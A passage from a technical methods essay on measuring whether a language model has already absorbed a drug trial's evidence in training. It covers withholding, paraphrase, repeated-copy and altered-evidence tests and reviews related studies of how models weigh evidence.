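This score is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is in units called nats because it uses natural logarithms. A score of zero means that the context did not change any of the probabilities.

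The *susceptibility score* describes a question together with the person or place it concerns. It is the average persuasion score over many contexts, weighted by each context's probability. This average equals the mutual information between context and answer, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the answer once the context is known. It can't exceed the initial uncertainty, which for a yes-or-no question is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

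Du and colleagues took 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or official language, from YAGO, a public database. For each kind, they used 50 real entities and 50 that GPT-4 had invented, and wrote 600 contexts, six for each entity. Some contexts stated an answer plainly, some added a word such as "definitely", and some denied it. Each entity appeared in two yes-or-no questions, which they call closed, and two open ones, such as "What is the capital of Slovenia?" They tested six Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia suits the purpose because its training data, the Pile, is public and searchable. Calculating the probability of every possible answer would have taken too much computation, so the team used only next-token probabilities.

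In the version with 6.9 billion parameters, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions and 61 with closed questions. The difference generally grew with model size and was not significant in the smallest model. The team also counted how often each entity appeared in the Pile within 50 words of the correct answer. Susceptibility fell as this count rose, but the rank correlation was only −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in ranks. More clearly, very common entities seldom had high susceptibility, while rare ones could have high or low susceptibility.

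These results fit the idea behind the withholding test, since a model's answers tend to shift less when it reads about a subject it saw more of in training. They don't measure the absorbed share, because the contexts were random statements, including one that gives the capital of Slovenia as Oz. A small shift after that statement means the model rejected a falsehood, but after a trial report it could mean the model had already absorbed the trial. Because the correlation is weak, a small shift is also poor evidence of how often a particular fact occurred in training.

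Du and colleagues found that the persuasion score was fairly stable between two phrasings of a closed question. It was less stable between two phrasings of an open question, where an incomplete sentence such as "The capital of Slovenia is" allows more continuations than the full question does. Contexts that named the entity usually scored higher than contexts that did not, and the difference was significant for 83 to 100% of the closed questions, depending on the model.

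For the reviewer, the main drawback of the persuasion score is that it has no direction. If the trial raises her model's answer from 75% to 92.3%, the score is

0.923 × ln (0.923/0.75) + 0.077 × ln (0.077/0.25) = 0.10 nats

The KL divergence is about 0.10 nats for both a rise from 75% to 92.3% and a drop from 75% to about 54%. It also depends on the starting point. The trial's full strength of 1.386 takes a model from 50% to 80% (0.19 nats), from 75% to 92.3% (0.10 nats), or from 92.3% to 98.0% (0.03 nats). A verifier who divided these scores by the evidence strength would therefore find more apparent overlap in models that were already confident. The shift in log-odds is the same in all three cases, and its sign shows the direction of the change. The KL divergence is more useful for questions with many possible answers, where no single pair of log-odds describes the change.

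### Forecasts before and after the news

Forecasting questions are closer to the reviewer's situation, because the evidence arrives on a known date and people have forecast the same events. Yuan and colleagues built the EVOLVECAST test from 203 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, each with at least 100 human forecasts. They took a new comment on a question as a sign that news had arrived, searched for articles from the week before the comment, and kept the one closest to it in meaning. This produced 1,613 question-article pairs. Six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters made one forecast from the question alone and another with the article's title and headline. Yuan and colleagues compared the change between a model's two forecasts with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

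The researchers sorted the changes into up, down and roughly still. The changes in the models' stated confidence agreed with the crowd's in 22 to 35% of cases, while random choice would agree in a third. Agreement was much higher when the researchers asked the models outright whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. For a reasoning model based on Llama with 8 billion parameters, it rose from 34% to 49%. The headlines evidently contained usable information that was lost when one coarse, noisy number was subtracted from another. The reviewer can use the direct question as a quick check. If the model replies that the trial should raise the probability, but the measured shift is negative, the shift is probably noise.

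Agreement fell from 35% to 32% in one model and from 34% to 30% in another when the models received every news item since the question opened instead of only the latest. That is a reason to supply one piece of evidence at a time.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models update too cautiously, which would make a withholding test overstate overlap. The size of the effect is hard to judge from their data. Each prompt stated the current date, and prompts with the news gave a later date, so the forecast made with the news could differ because less time remained. They also converted the crowd's probabilities with a formula that turns complete certainty into a score of 0.73, which shrinks the human changes relative to the models'.

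The developers had not disclosed exactly when the models' training data ended, so the team used questions posted after October 2023. They argue that subtracting one answer from the other largely cancels the effect of what a model learned in training. This holds for knowledge that raises both answers equally, but not if the training data already included the news. The models are also small by current standards, so their caution may not carry over to larger ones.

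The human comparison is still useful, because often nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for a news item. The crowd's change in log-odds could then stand in for the strength of the evidence, but only roughly, since the crowd reacts to everything that happened in the meantime and not just to one article.

### When the evidence is somebody else's probability

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also asked models the same questions with and without added information. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the outcomes in training. For questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, some prompts included the crowd's forecast from the day the researchers assembled the question set. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better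 and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 76 such questions, with a prompt that set out steps for reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.133 without the crowd's forecast and 0.107 with it. The crowd's forecast therefore contained information that the model's answers lacked without it.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on a forecasting forum, extends the comparison to 2,916 matched pairs from 30 runs of the benchmark's own models. On its index, higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, and 29 of the 30 runs improved. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' own contribution made the forecast worse.

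Some models add almost nothing to the evidence they are given. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompts. It repeated the market's exact figure for 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the market's.

A withholding test doesn't work if the model copies a number from the prompt. Suppose the reviewer's evidence is a colleague's estimate of 60% instead of the trial, and the colleague reached it independently by starting from even odds and updating on favourable data. Without the estimate, the model says 75%. With it, a model that combined the two would go up to 82%, but a model that copies goes down to 60%. The shift is then −0.69, which measures only the distance between the model's number and the colleague's.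 The reviewer should therefore supply the data behind an opinion and leave out its final figure. If she has only the figure, she can repeat the supplied query with a different figure. If the model's answer matches whichever figure is in the prompt, it can't be used to measure overlap.

### Equal answers that respond differently

Even without copying, two answers of 75% given without the evidence may change by different amounts once the same evidence is shown. One reason, which applies even to an ideal reasoner, is that an estimate based on more data moves less when new evidence arrives. Suppose two people start out knowing nothing about a coin. One sees one head in two tosses, and the other sees 32 heads in 64. Both give heads a probability of 50% on the next toss. If both then see 12 heads in 16 more tosses, the standard formula (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2) gives 70% for the first person and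 only 55% for the second.

Li and colleagues distinguish a belief's *content*, which is the current prediction, from its *weight*, which is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. They tested whether weight in language models follows the amount of evidence. A list of 64 coin tosses and a summary such as "32 heads and 32 tails" contain the same evidence about the coin, so an ideal reasoner would give both the same content and the same weight. They selected lists and summaries for which a model's estimates agreed within 0.02, then added the same sixteen new tosses to each.

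In five of the six models that the team ran on its own computers, the matched estimates diverged. Four models' estimates moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list, while Qwen3.8-27B's moved 2.5 times as far after a list as after a summary. Qwen3-32B's estimates moved equally when the question was about the next toss, but summaries had five times the weight of lists when the team asked for the expected number of heads in a hundred tosses.

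The weight in tosses comes from comparing how strongly the final estimate depended on the old share of heads and on the new share. If the old share has four times the influence of sixteen new tosses, the old belief is worth 64 tosses. Across nine openly available models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 tosses were worth between 20 and 53 as a list and between 9 and 151 as a summary. Larger models came no closer to 64, but reasoning before answering brought three of the models closer. They wrote out the counts and added the new tosses to them, and the 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 in either form. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a list of the same tosses.

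So two equal probabilities can shift by different amounts after the same evidence, at least for coins. These experiments put both the old and the new evidence in the prompt, and nobody has shown that beliefs from training data behave the same way. Still, if the reviewer's prompt contains background material, such as a summary of earlier studies, the form of that material may change the shift. She should therefore keep it identical in both queries and let the model reason before it answers.

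The other reason concerns the question. If she asks how likely the next patient is to improve, the answer depends on an unknown rate, like the coin's. The correct shift then depends on how many patients the model already has data on, so the trial has no single evidence strength to compare the shift with. A yes-or-no hypothesis with fixed likelihoods avoids this problem. The trial then multiplies an ideal reasoner's odds by 4 whether the starting 75% rests on two earlier studies or two hundred, as long as those studies are independent of the trial.

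## Rewording and repeating the evidence

The control queries so far changed the question or the text around the trial report, but the reviewer can also change the report itself. In a *paraphrase test*, she supplies the same evidence in different words and checks that the shift stays the same. In a *repeated-copy test*, she supplies the same evidence twice in one prompt and checks that the second copy has no effect.

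### The paraphrase test

The reviewer writes several versions of the trial report that contain the same facts. She runs a separate supplied query for each version and calculates each shift. If the model's answer depends only on the report's meaning, the shifts should be equal apart from noise. If they differ by more than noise, something other than the trial's result contributed to at least one of them.

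The cause may be style, since a confident summary can raise the model's answer more than a cautious abstract with the same figures. It may be a source label, such as the name of a famous journal. Or the model may recognise the published text from its training data and respond differently to a version that was not in that data. The reviewer can separate the effects of the label and the wording by varying each independently. The shifts below are invented.

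| | Journal named | No journal named |
|---|---|---|
| Published abstract | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Reworded abstract | 1.20 | 1.18 |

Naming the journal hardly changes the shift here, but rewording the abstract raises it by almost 0.4. With the journal named, the absorbed share is 0.39 for the published abstract and 0.13 for the reworded one. Perhaps the model had already absorbed the trial and recognised the published abstract, but treated the reworded version as a new trial. In that case, the smaller shift is more accurate. Or perhaps the abstract's cautious style made the model change its answer less, in which case the larger shift is more accurate. Averaging the two shifts would be wrong in either case. Testing more paraphrases can help decide between these explanations. If cautiously worded ones also give shifts near 1.2, style is the less likely explanation.

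A model can reasonably respond to the source label, since a sensible reader also trusts a named journal more than an anonymous paragraph. In the arithmetic experiments in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, models gave more weight to their own earlier answer when a competing number came from a user than when the same number came from a tool. That may be reasonable if tools make fewer errors. The reviewer should use the label that matches how she received the trial.

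Agreement across paraphrases does not show that the trial was new to the model. The reason is clear from subtracting one shift from another:

shift with version A − shift with version B = supplied log-odds with A − supplied log-odds with B

Comparing paraphrases of the evidence can't measure overlap. Overlap is a property of the answer the model gives when the evidence is withheld, and the shift for each paraphrase is measured from that same answer, so it cancels when the shifts are compared. An ideal model would give the same answer to each paraphrase whether the trial was new to it or already absorbed.

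### Checking that a paraphrase is faithful

If the abstract reports that the drug relieved pain in patients under 60 and a paraphrase leaves out the age limit, the paraphrase has changed the evidence, so the shift should change too. Deliberate changes to the content belong to a separate test, so the reviewer has to rule out accidental ones in this one.

She can start by listing the numbers, names and dates in both versions and looking for anything added or missing. Software can do part of this work. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026), a study of duplicated news, measures the share of names, figures and quotations in a later article that do not appear in an earlier one. For the study, phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, rewrote 200 news articles with instructions to keep every fact, name and number. In the median rewrite, 21% of these items still matched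 nothing in the original. Some mismatches are harmless, because the score requires exact matches and counts a shortened quotation as new.

The score also misses serious changes. It counts only additions, so a paraphrase that leaves out half the results can get a perfect score. Metales and colleagues point out that "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" contain the same names, so the score can miss a reversal in meaning.

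A high score from a program that rates how similar two texts are in meaning does not show that the texts contain the same evidence. Depending on the program, the median similarity to the original was 0.89 to 0.98 for the rewrites and 0.84 to 0.94 for independent articles about the same event.

A better check is to re-estimate the strength of the evidence. Someone who hasn't seen the model's answers reads each version separately and judges how often such a result would appear if the drug works and if it doesn't. Suppose the estimates are 60% and 15% for the abstract but 60% and 30% for a paraphrase. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2, so the paraphrase has half the strength of the original. The reviewer should discard it before she sees how much it shifted the model's answer, because otherwise she may be tempted to keep only the versions that agree.

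### The repeated-copy test

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) explains double counting with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a story in a newspaper and buys another copy to check it. Likewise, a second copy of the trial in the same prompt adds no evidence, so it should not move the log-odds. Any change it does cause measures the model's double counting.

The reviewer compares two prompts, one with two copies of the trial and one with a single copy plus irrelevant text of the same length. The irrelevant text controls for length, which Kim and colleagues found can change an answer on its own. Suppose the model answers 85% with one copy and 90% with two. The second copy has raised the log-odds by 0.46, about a third of the trial's full strength of 1.386, so the model has treated it as about a third of a new trial.

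A result like this also casts doubt on the main test. A model that counts the trial twice within a prompt may also count it again after absorbing it in training. Part of the original shift could then come from double counting, and the estimate of the absorbed share would be too low. Nobody seems to have shown that one kind of double counting predicts the other, so the reviewer can't correct the share by subtracting 0.46. A result of zero wouldn't rule out double counting of absorbed evidence either, because it is easier to match two identical passages in a prompt than to match a passage to what the model absorbed in training.

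Some current models pass a version of this test and others fail it. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, three agreeing reports with perfectly correlated errors should have counted as one independent report. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.9, Qwen2.5-32B as 3.4 and Gemma-3-27B as 5.5.

Shao and colleagues also replaced one of the six reports in a prompt with a verbatim copy or a paraphrase of another. For Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the difference between copy and paraphrase was at most 0.0006. However, the prompt gave the origin of every report, so the models did not have to recognise the paraphrase themselves.

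Models also respond to copies of ordinary text. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) compared prompts with three records of evidence to prompts with six, the extra three being copies. The copies moved the answers by more than a preset margin in all eight combinations of model and subject area. The experiment also included six-record prompts of the same total length with different evidence in place of the copies, which is a good control for a repeated-copy test.

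### Copied news reports

Metales and colleagues ran the largest test of copies described here. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, such as a birthplace for Ta Tasken, so that no model could know the answer from training. Four models then judged each claim true or false after reading one or more one-sentence reports, usually attributed to different invented newspapers. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. The table shows the share each model accepted after reading reports.

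| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies and a note that they have one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| phi4 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Two additional copies made Llama 3.2 accept 52 claims that it had rejected, and it did not reject any that it had accepted. Phi4 switched to accepting 55 claims and also switched none to rejection. The increases for the two Gemini models were not statistically significant, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had little room to increase because it accepted nearly everything after one report. Limiting the answers to true and false did not create the effect, because acceptance still rose from 0.33 to 0.96 for phi4 and from 0.11 to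 0.59 for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the models could also answer "unsure".

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims after three identical reports and 100% after three differently worded ones. This may be reasonable, since three newspapers that describe a fact in their own words may have checked it separately, while three identical texts almost certainly have one origin. But a tester who puts three paraphrases of one trial into a prompt may make them look like three trials.

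A note that the three copies were reprints of one wire story had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, acceptance dropped to zero, and the model also stopped accepting true claims about invented people. If it had counted the copies as one report, acceptance would have returned to about 0.64, the rate for a single report. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note as a warning.

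The newspapers' names mattered as well. When all three copies came from the same newspaper, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) similarly measures the effect of repeated reports separately from the effect of several speakers. In a repeated-copy test, the reviewer should give both copies of the trial the same source label, because a second journal's name would make one copy look like a second source.

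More copies don't always have a larger effect. Both smaller models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Length doesn't explain the drop for phi4, which still accepted 93% when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. The reviewer should start with two copies, because a test with ten could miss double counting that occurs with two or three.

Metales and colleagues do not claim that differently worded reports are independent, or that any of the models can identify independent reporting. They also warn against treating the acceptance rates as those of a deployed fact-checking system. Repetition had less effect on claims the models already knew something about. For false claims that contradicted known facts, phi4's acceptance rose from 7% with no report to 24% with three copies.

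The figures in the table are shares of claims, not probabilities. If a model's probability was just below its threshold for most of the claims, a small increase could have changed its answer on all of those claims. The rise from 0.21 to 0.90 therefore can't be converted into log-odds and compared with an evidence strength.

### Several publications from one trial

Medical evidence often repeats in a less obvious form. A trial's main report may be followed by a subgroup analysis or a long-term follow-up, each with its own title and journal. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat such publications as separate studies.

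One of their cases concerns erenumab, a migraine drug. The models first saw the main report of a trial called STRIVE. They then had to choose whether a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of another trial, ARISE, added independent evidence. GPT-5.5 chose ARISE in all 10 attempts. But when it was given both STRIVE publications in separate conversations and assessed the combined evidence, it marked the later analysis as independent corroboration in all 5 attempts.

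The results were the same for an asthma drug and for a class of kidney drugs. Over the three cases, GPT-5.5 identified the independent trial in all 30 attempts but gave the same-trial publication too much credit in all 15 assessments. Qwen3-4B made the same error in the two cases where its assessments were usable. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B failed at the first step, identifying the independent trial. They chose correctly in 5 of 10 attempts per case, the score a model would get by always picking the publication in the same position.

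In all 45 control attempts, where the prompt either repeated a report exactly or added nothing, GPT-5.5 treated the evidence as duplicated or unchanged. A model can therefore pass a test that repeats a report verbatim and still double-count a second publication from the same trial.

The difference between recognising a shared trial and allowing for it may partly come from the prompts. The first task's prompt included the rule that another publication from the same study is not independent, but the second task's basic prompt did not. GPT-5.5 did not apply this rule reliably without being told to, but when Krishna and colleagues added it to the second prompt in the kidney case, the model stopped making the error in all five attempts, though Qwen3-4B did not. An instruction to group the publications by trial also helped GPT-5.5 in two later cases.

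The experiment covers few trials, and the repeated attempts show only how stable the answers are. It recorded whether the model marked a publication as independent, not how far the model's probability moved. Krishna and colleagues chose this measure because a later publication can add real detail that justifies some change in the model's assessment. For the same reason, a long-term follow-up would be a poor second copy for the reviewer's test. A press release with exactly the same figures as the abstract would be better, because the correct further change in probability would be close to zero.

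Similarity between texts is a poor guide to which publications share a trial. Krishna and colleagues also compared passages from two trials of a treatment for septic shock. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the main result of the first trial scored 0.92 for similarity to a passage from the second trial, but only 0.85 for similarity to another passage from the first.

### One version per prompt

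Each paraphrase needs its own query because models may count differently worded versions of one result as several results. Suppose the model has absorbed half of the reviewer's trial, so that one version gives a shift of 0.693. If she puts two versions in the same prompt and the model counts both, the shift is 1.386. She would then calculate an absorbed share of zero instead of 0.50, add the whole trial to the model's withheld report, and count half of the trial twice.

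A search tool can cause the same error without her knowledge. In a sample of 200,000 news articles, Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% to a near-copy from another outlet, which they consider a lower bound. Their program for comparing texts linked none of the 600 rewrites produced by three language models. So if the search tool stays on, even a check for duplicate text may miss reworded versions of the trial.

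## Altering the evidence

A shift near zero can mean that the model had already learned the trial's result, or that it hardly responds to trial reports. Rewording the report can't distinguish these explanations because the content stays the same. If the reviewer instead changes the trial's result by a known amount, a model that uses the report should also change its answer by a known amount.

### What each alteration should do

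The reviewer can reverse the finding, so that the drug does no better than the placebo. She can weaken it gradually, for example by making the trial smaller. She can change the drug's name in the report while still asking about the original drug. Or she can replace the trial with an invented one of equal strength.

The table shows how an ideal reasoner would answer, in log-odds and percentages. The original trial again has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the model's other evidence has a ratio of 3. When the drug does not work, the weakened trial comes out favourable 30% of the time instead of 15%, which lowers its ratio to 2.

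| Text in the prompt | Evidence strength | Answer if the trial is new to the model | Answer if the model has absorbed the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (withheld query) | – | 1.099 (75%) | 2.485 (92.3%) |
| Original trial | 1.386 | 2.485 (92.3%) | 2.485 (92.3%) |
| Weakened trial | 0.693 | 1.792 (85.7%) | 1.792 (85.7%) |
| Inconclusive trial | 0 | 1.099 (75%) | 1.099 (75%) |
| Reversed trial | −0.754 | 0.345 (58.5%) | 0.345 (58.5%) |
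| Same trial of an unrelated drug | 0 | 1.099 (75%) | 2.485 (92.3%) |
| Invented second trial of the same drug | 1.386 | 2.485 (92.3%) | 3.871 (98.0%) |

The reversed trial is weaker evidence than the original. An unfavourable result appears 40% of the time if the drug works and 85% if it doesn't, so its likelihood ratio is 0.47 and its strength is −0.754. A tester who expected −1.386 would think an ideal model was under-reacting.

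The last column's figures for the weakened, inconclusive and reversed versions are for a model that accepts the new text as the correct account of the trial. If the model instead treats the reversed report as describing a second trial, it should answer 85.0%. If it treats the report as a mistake, it should stay at 92.3%. Naming the trial in the text makes the model less likely to assume a second trial but more likely to assume a mistake.

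The gap between the original and reversed versions is 2.140 in both columns, so comparing altered versions with each other measures how strongly the trial's result affects the model's answer, not overlap. Comparing paraphrases doesn't measure overlap either. The columns do differ in how far each version's answer is from the withheld answer. If the trial is new to the model, the original raises the log-odds by 1.386 and the reversed version lowers them by 0.754. If the model has absorbed the trial, the original changes nothing and the reversed version lowers them by 2.140. A model has probably absorbed the trial if its answer doesn't change with the original but changes sharply with the reversed version.

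### Response curves

A graded series of versions gives a *response curve*, which plots the model's log-odds against the evidence strength of each version. An ideal reasoner's curve has a slope of 1. Strength is easiest to control in artificial evidence such as coin tosses. Li and colleagues added 8, 16 or 32 new tosses with 25% or 75% heads. For trial reports, someone who hasn't seen the model's answers has to rate the strength of each version.

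The log-odds below are invented. All three models give a withheld answer of 2.49.

| Version | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1.386) | 2.49 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| Weakened (0.693) | 1.79 | 2.49 | 1.79 |
| Inconclusive (0) | 1.10 | 2.49 | 2.30 |
| Reversed (−0.754) | 0.35 | 2.49 | 2.49 |

All three models have a shift of zero for the original trial, so the basic test would give each an absorbed share of 1. Only model A's curve clearly supports that value. Model B's curve is flat because its answer stays the same whatever result the report gives. Its withheld answer may rest entirely on the drug's chemistry, so its absorbed share is unknown. Model C responds to a modest change but returns to its withheld answer once the text contradicts what it learned in training. This suggests that it learned something about the trial, though a strong prior from other sources could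 have the same effect. If the reviewer tested only the original and reversed versions, she couldn't tell B from C.

A curve similar to model C's appeared in early work on altered documents. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 factual questions, with and without a document that contained the answer. The researchers then changed the answer in the document. They multiplied drug doses, sports records and figures from the news by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. They changed names slightly, significantly or comically, so Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

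One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document. It switched to 30 or 45 mg when the document contained those figures, and returned to 20 mg when the document contained 3, 12 or 300 mg. On average, models were less likely to adopt a figure the further it was from the truth. They also adopted the document's answer less often when they had given their own first answer a high probability. For each 10-percentage-point rise in that probability, adoption fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

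The models also differed a lot. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. These models are long out of date, and the prompts told them to use the document. The experiment also graded changes by their distance from the truth, which isn't the same as evidence strength, and it counted adopted answers instead of measuring log-odds.

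*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) used simpler alterations on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The main set had 47,299 prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". On average, the models gave the real capital 30% of the time. Larger models tended to give it more often, although this varied between model families. Seventeen of the 31 models also gave it more often for countries that people write about a lot, but the two largest Qwen3 models did not.

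The wording of the question could matter more than any of this. With the format above, Qwen3-14B never gave the real capital. When the prompt kept the same false statement but ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model gave the real capital 95% of the time. A tester who used only one format would conclude that the model either always or almost never follows the text, depending on the format.

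Irrelevant text had large effects too. A 128-token passage about plant cells, placed between the false statement and the question, raised Pythia-2.8B's share of false answers from 29% to 93%. The same passage lowered one Ministral model's share by 39 percentage points. The reviewer therefore has to measure a model's responsiveness herself, with the same prompt she uses for the main test, rather than look it up.

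Fouilhé and colleagues also asked their questions without any false statement. When the prompt named a false author for a book, smaller models never gave the real one. Many of these models couldn't name the real author without the false statement either, so their answers don't show that the prompt overrode something they had learned. The study used prompts without a chat format and limited answers to ten tokens, so its percentages may not apply to chat models that reason before they answer.

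### Rewriting the key passages

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LASTINGBENCH*, altered evidence to repair reading tests that had leaked into training data. A model may answer such a test from memory instead of reading the passages. For each suspect question, a reasoning model located the passages that supported the answer. The researchers then had those passages rewritten to support a different answer and put them back into the full text. A model that reads the new text should give the new answer, and the old answer is marked wrong.

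They rewrote between 61% and 81% of the questions in four tests, and most models' scores fell. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, GPT-4o's share of exactly correct answers fell from 0.69 to 0.45 and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.72 to 0.42. A few scores rose. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's score on another test rose from 0.23 to 0.33.

The drop is a change in score, not in probability, and it measures how much the score depended on the passages agreeing with what the model had learned elsewhere. It can also have other causes. A rewritten passage may conflict with unchanged passages, or the new fact may be absurd. In Fang and colleagues' illustration of their method, Dubai becomes Mars, which a model might reject even if it had never seen the question. A drop on questions that the model can't answer without the passages would suggest such problems, but it can't be seen in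 an average over the whole test.

They also tried to choose the rewrites that most contradicted the model's knowledge. They picked the rewrite that most reduced the question's *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It isn't obvious why a passage that makes the question easier to predict should be one that contradicts the model's knowledge. With random alternative answers instead, GPT-4o's score still fell from 0.69 to 0.49, so the choice of rewrite explains little of its drop.

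### When the model judges the text

A reversed finding is most informative when the model has absorbed the trial, but that is also when the reversal looks most like a mistake. Suppose the model's training has left it 99% sure that the trial was favourable, and passages like the one in the prompt misstate a result 10% of the time. After reading that the trial was unfavourable, an ideal reasoner would raise the chance that it really was from 1% to

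0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 8.3%

The model's probability that the drug works would then fall only from 92.0% to 89.5%, whereas believing the passage would lower it to 58.5%. This shift of −0.30 in log-odds would mainly reflect the model's judgement that the passage is wrong, but the reviewer might conclude that the model hardly uses trial results.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* derives a general version of this rule for a source that proposes an answer. How far an ideal reasoner shifts towards that answer depends on how reliable the source is and how often it would make that particular error. A tenfold change in a dose could be a misplaced decimal point, so it warrants more suspicion than an equally wrong figure that no common slip would produce. The reviewer should therefore avoid alterations that look like typing errors.

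Models don't always flag implausible text, though. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 clinical questions and the trial reports that answer them, and replaced the treatment's name in both with a made-up word, another medical treatment, an ordinary object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. Nine models had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or answer "uncertain". With the reports in the prompt, they answered much as they had for the real treatments. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers rose by more than 13 percentage points on average. For toxic substances, the reasoning in up to 80% of replies gave no sign that anything was wrong.

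The wording of the questions may explain part of this result, which looks like the opposite of the credibility problem. The questions took the form "Given these studies, is the outcome higher, lower, or the same?" A model can reasonably treat this as a question about what the studies found, regardless of what it has learned about mustard gas. The reviewer needs an answer about the drug itself, so her question should not mention the studies.

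She can check that the model has understood the alteration by asking it, in a separate query, what the report found. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used such checks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, where they gave models familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules. They tested whether a model could say which number comes next in base 9 before interpreting its errors in base-9 addition. If the reviewer's model can't say whether the drug beat the placebo in the altered report, its shift isn't evidence about memory or trust.

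Simple reversals can fail this check. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed "is" to "is not" in their statements about capitals, Pythia-12B preferred the named city over the real capital in 9% of cases, down from 51%. The smallest Pythia model preferred the named city in 96% of cases before the change and 97% after. It apparently responded to the city's name regardless of the "not".

### The matched-control estimate

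The *matched-control estimate* corrects the absorbed share for a model that reacts too little or too much to all evidence. It is a proposal, and nobody seems to have tested it. The reviewer invents a trial of the same kind and strength as the real one and runs withheld and supplied queries for it. No model can have absorbed this trial, so the shift shows how the model reacts to new evidence. Dividing that shift by the evidence strength gives the model's *responsiveness*, and the corrected share is

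absorbed share = 1 − real shift / (responsiveness × evidence strength)

Suppose the invented trial has a strength of 1.386 and raises the log-odds by 0.832, so the responsiveness is 0.6. The real trial, with the same strength, raises them by 0.2. The basic formula gives an absorbed share of 1 − 0.2/1.386 = 0.86. The corrected share is 1 − 0.2/0.832 = 0.76, because the real trial would have raised this model's log-odds by only 0.832 even if it had been new to the model.

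The correction matters most for models that handle all evidence badly, such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 in the earlier example. If they reacted the same way to an invented trial, their false shares of 0.72 and −0.30 would both become zero.

If the two trials are equally strong, the strength cancels, and the share is 1 minus the real shift divided by the control shift. The result then doesn't depend on the reviewer's figure of 1.386 or on the error rate the model assumes for such trials, which affects both shifts equally. She still has to make the control trial as strong as the real one, and copying the real trial's design and sample size helps. Asking the model to rate the strength directly is a poor shortcut, since *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that requests for a log-likelihood ratio in one step produced inflated values, often with the wrong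 sign.

The invented evidence must also be the same kind as the real evidence, because a model may respond more to some kinds than to others. In one of the biological domains that Igoe and colleagues tested, every model underweighted results for other drugs with the same mechanism. All except the models the team had trained for the task overweighted summaries of activity across all genes, which bear only indirectly on the hypothesis. An invented laboratory summary would therefore be a poor control for a clinical trial.

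The control should also start from about the same withheld answer. In the arithmetic experiments in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, models kept only 0.20 to 0.65 of their initial log-odds when new evidence arrived, while an ideal reasoner keeps all of them. Nobody has shown that this applies to drug trials, but suppose a model keeps 0.6 of its log-odds and then adds the full 1.386 for a new trial. Its answer shifts by 1.386 from 50%, but by only 0.39 from 92.3%, because it loses some of its initial confidence. A control that started at 50% would therefore show the full shift, and the reviewer would calculate an absorbed share of 0.72 for a real trial that started at 92.3%, even if that trial was new to the model. Adding invented background studies to the control's prompt can bring the two starting points closer.

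The reviewer also has to choose which drug the invented trial is about. If it is about the real drug, the model may give the invented trial too little weight because the trial is absent from its training data, or may confuse it with the real trial. Either error makes the control shift too small. If the shift falls from 0.832 to 0.4 as a result, the calculated share falls from 0.76 to 0.50, which understates the overlap.

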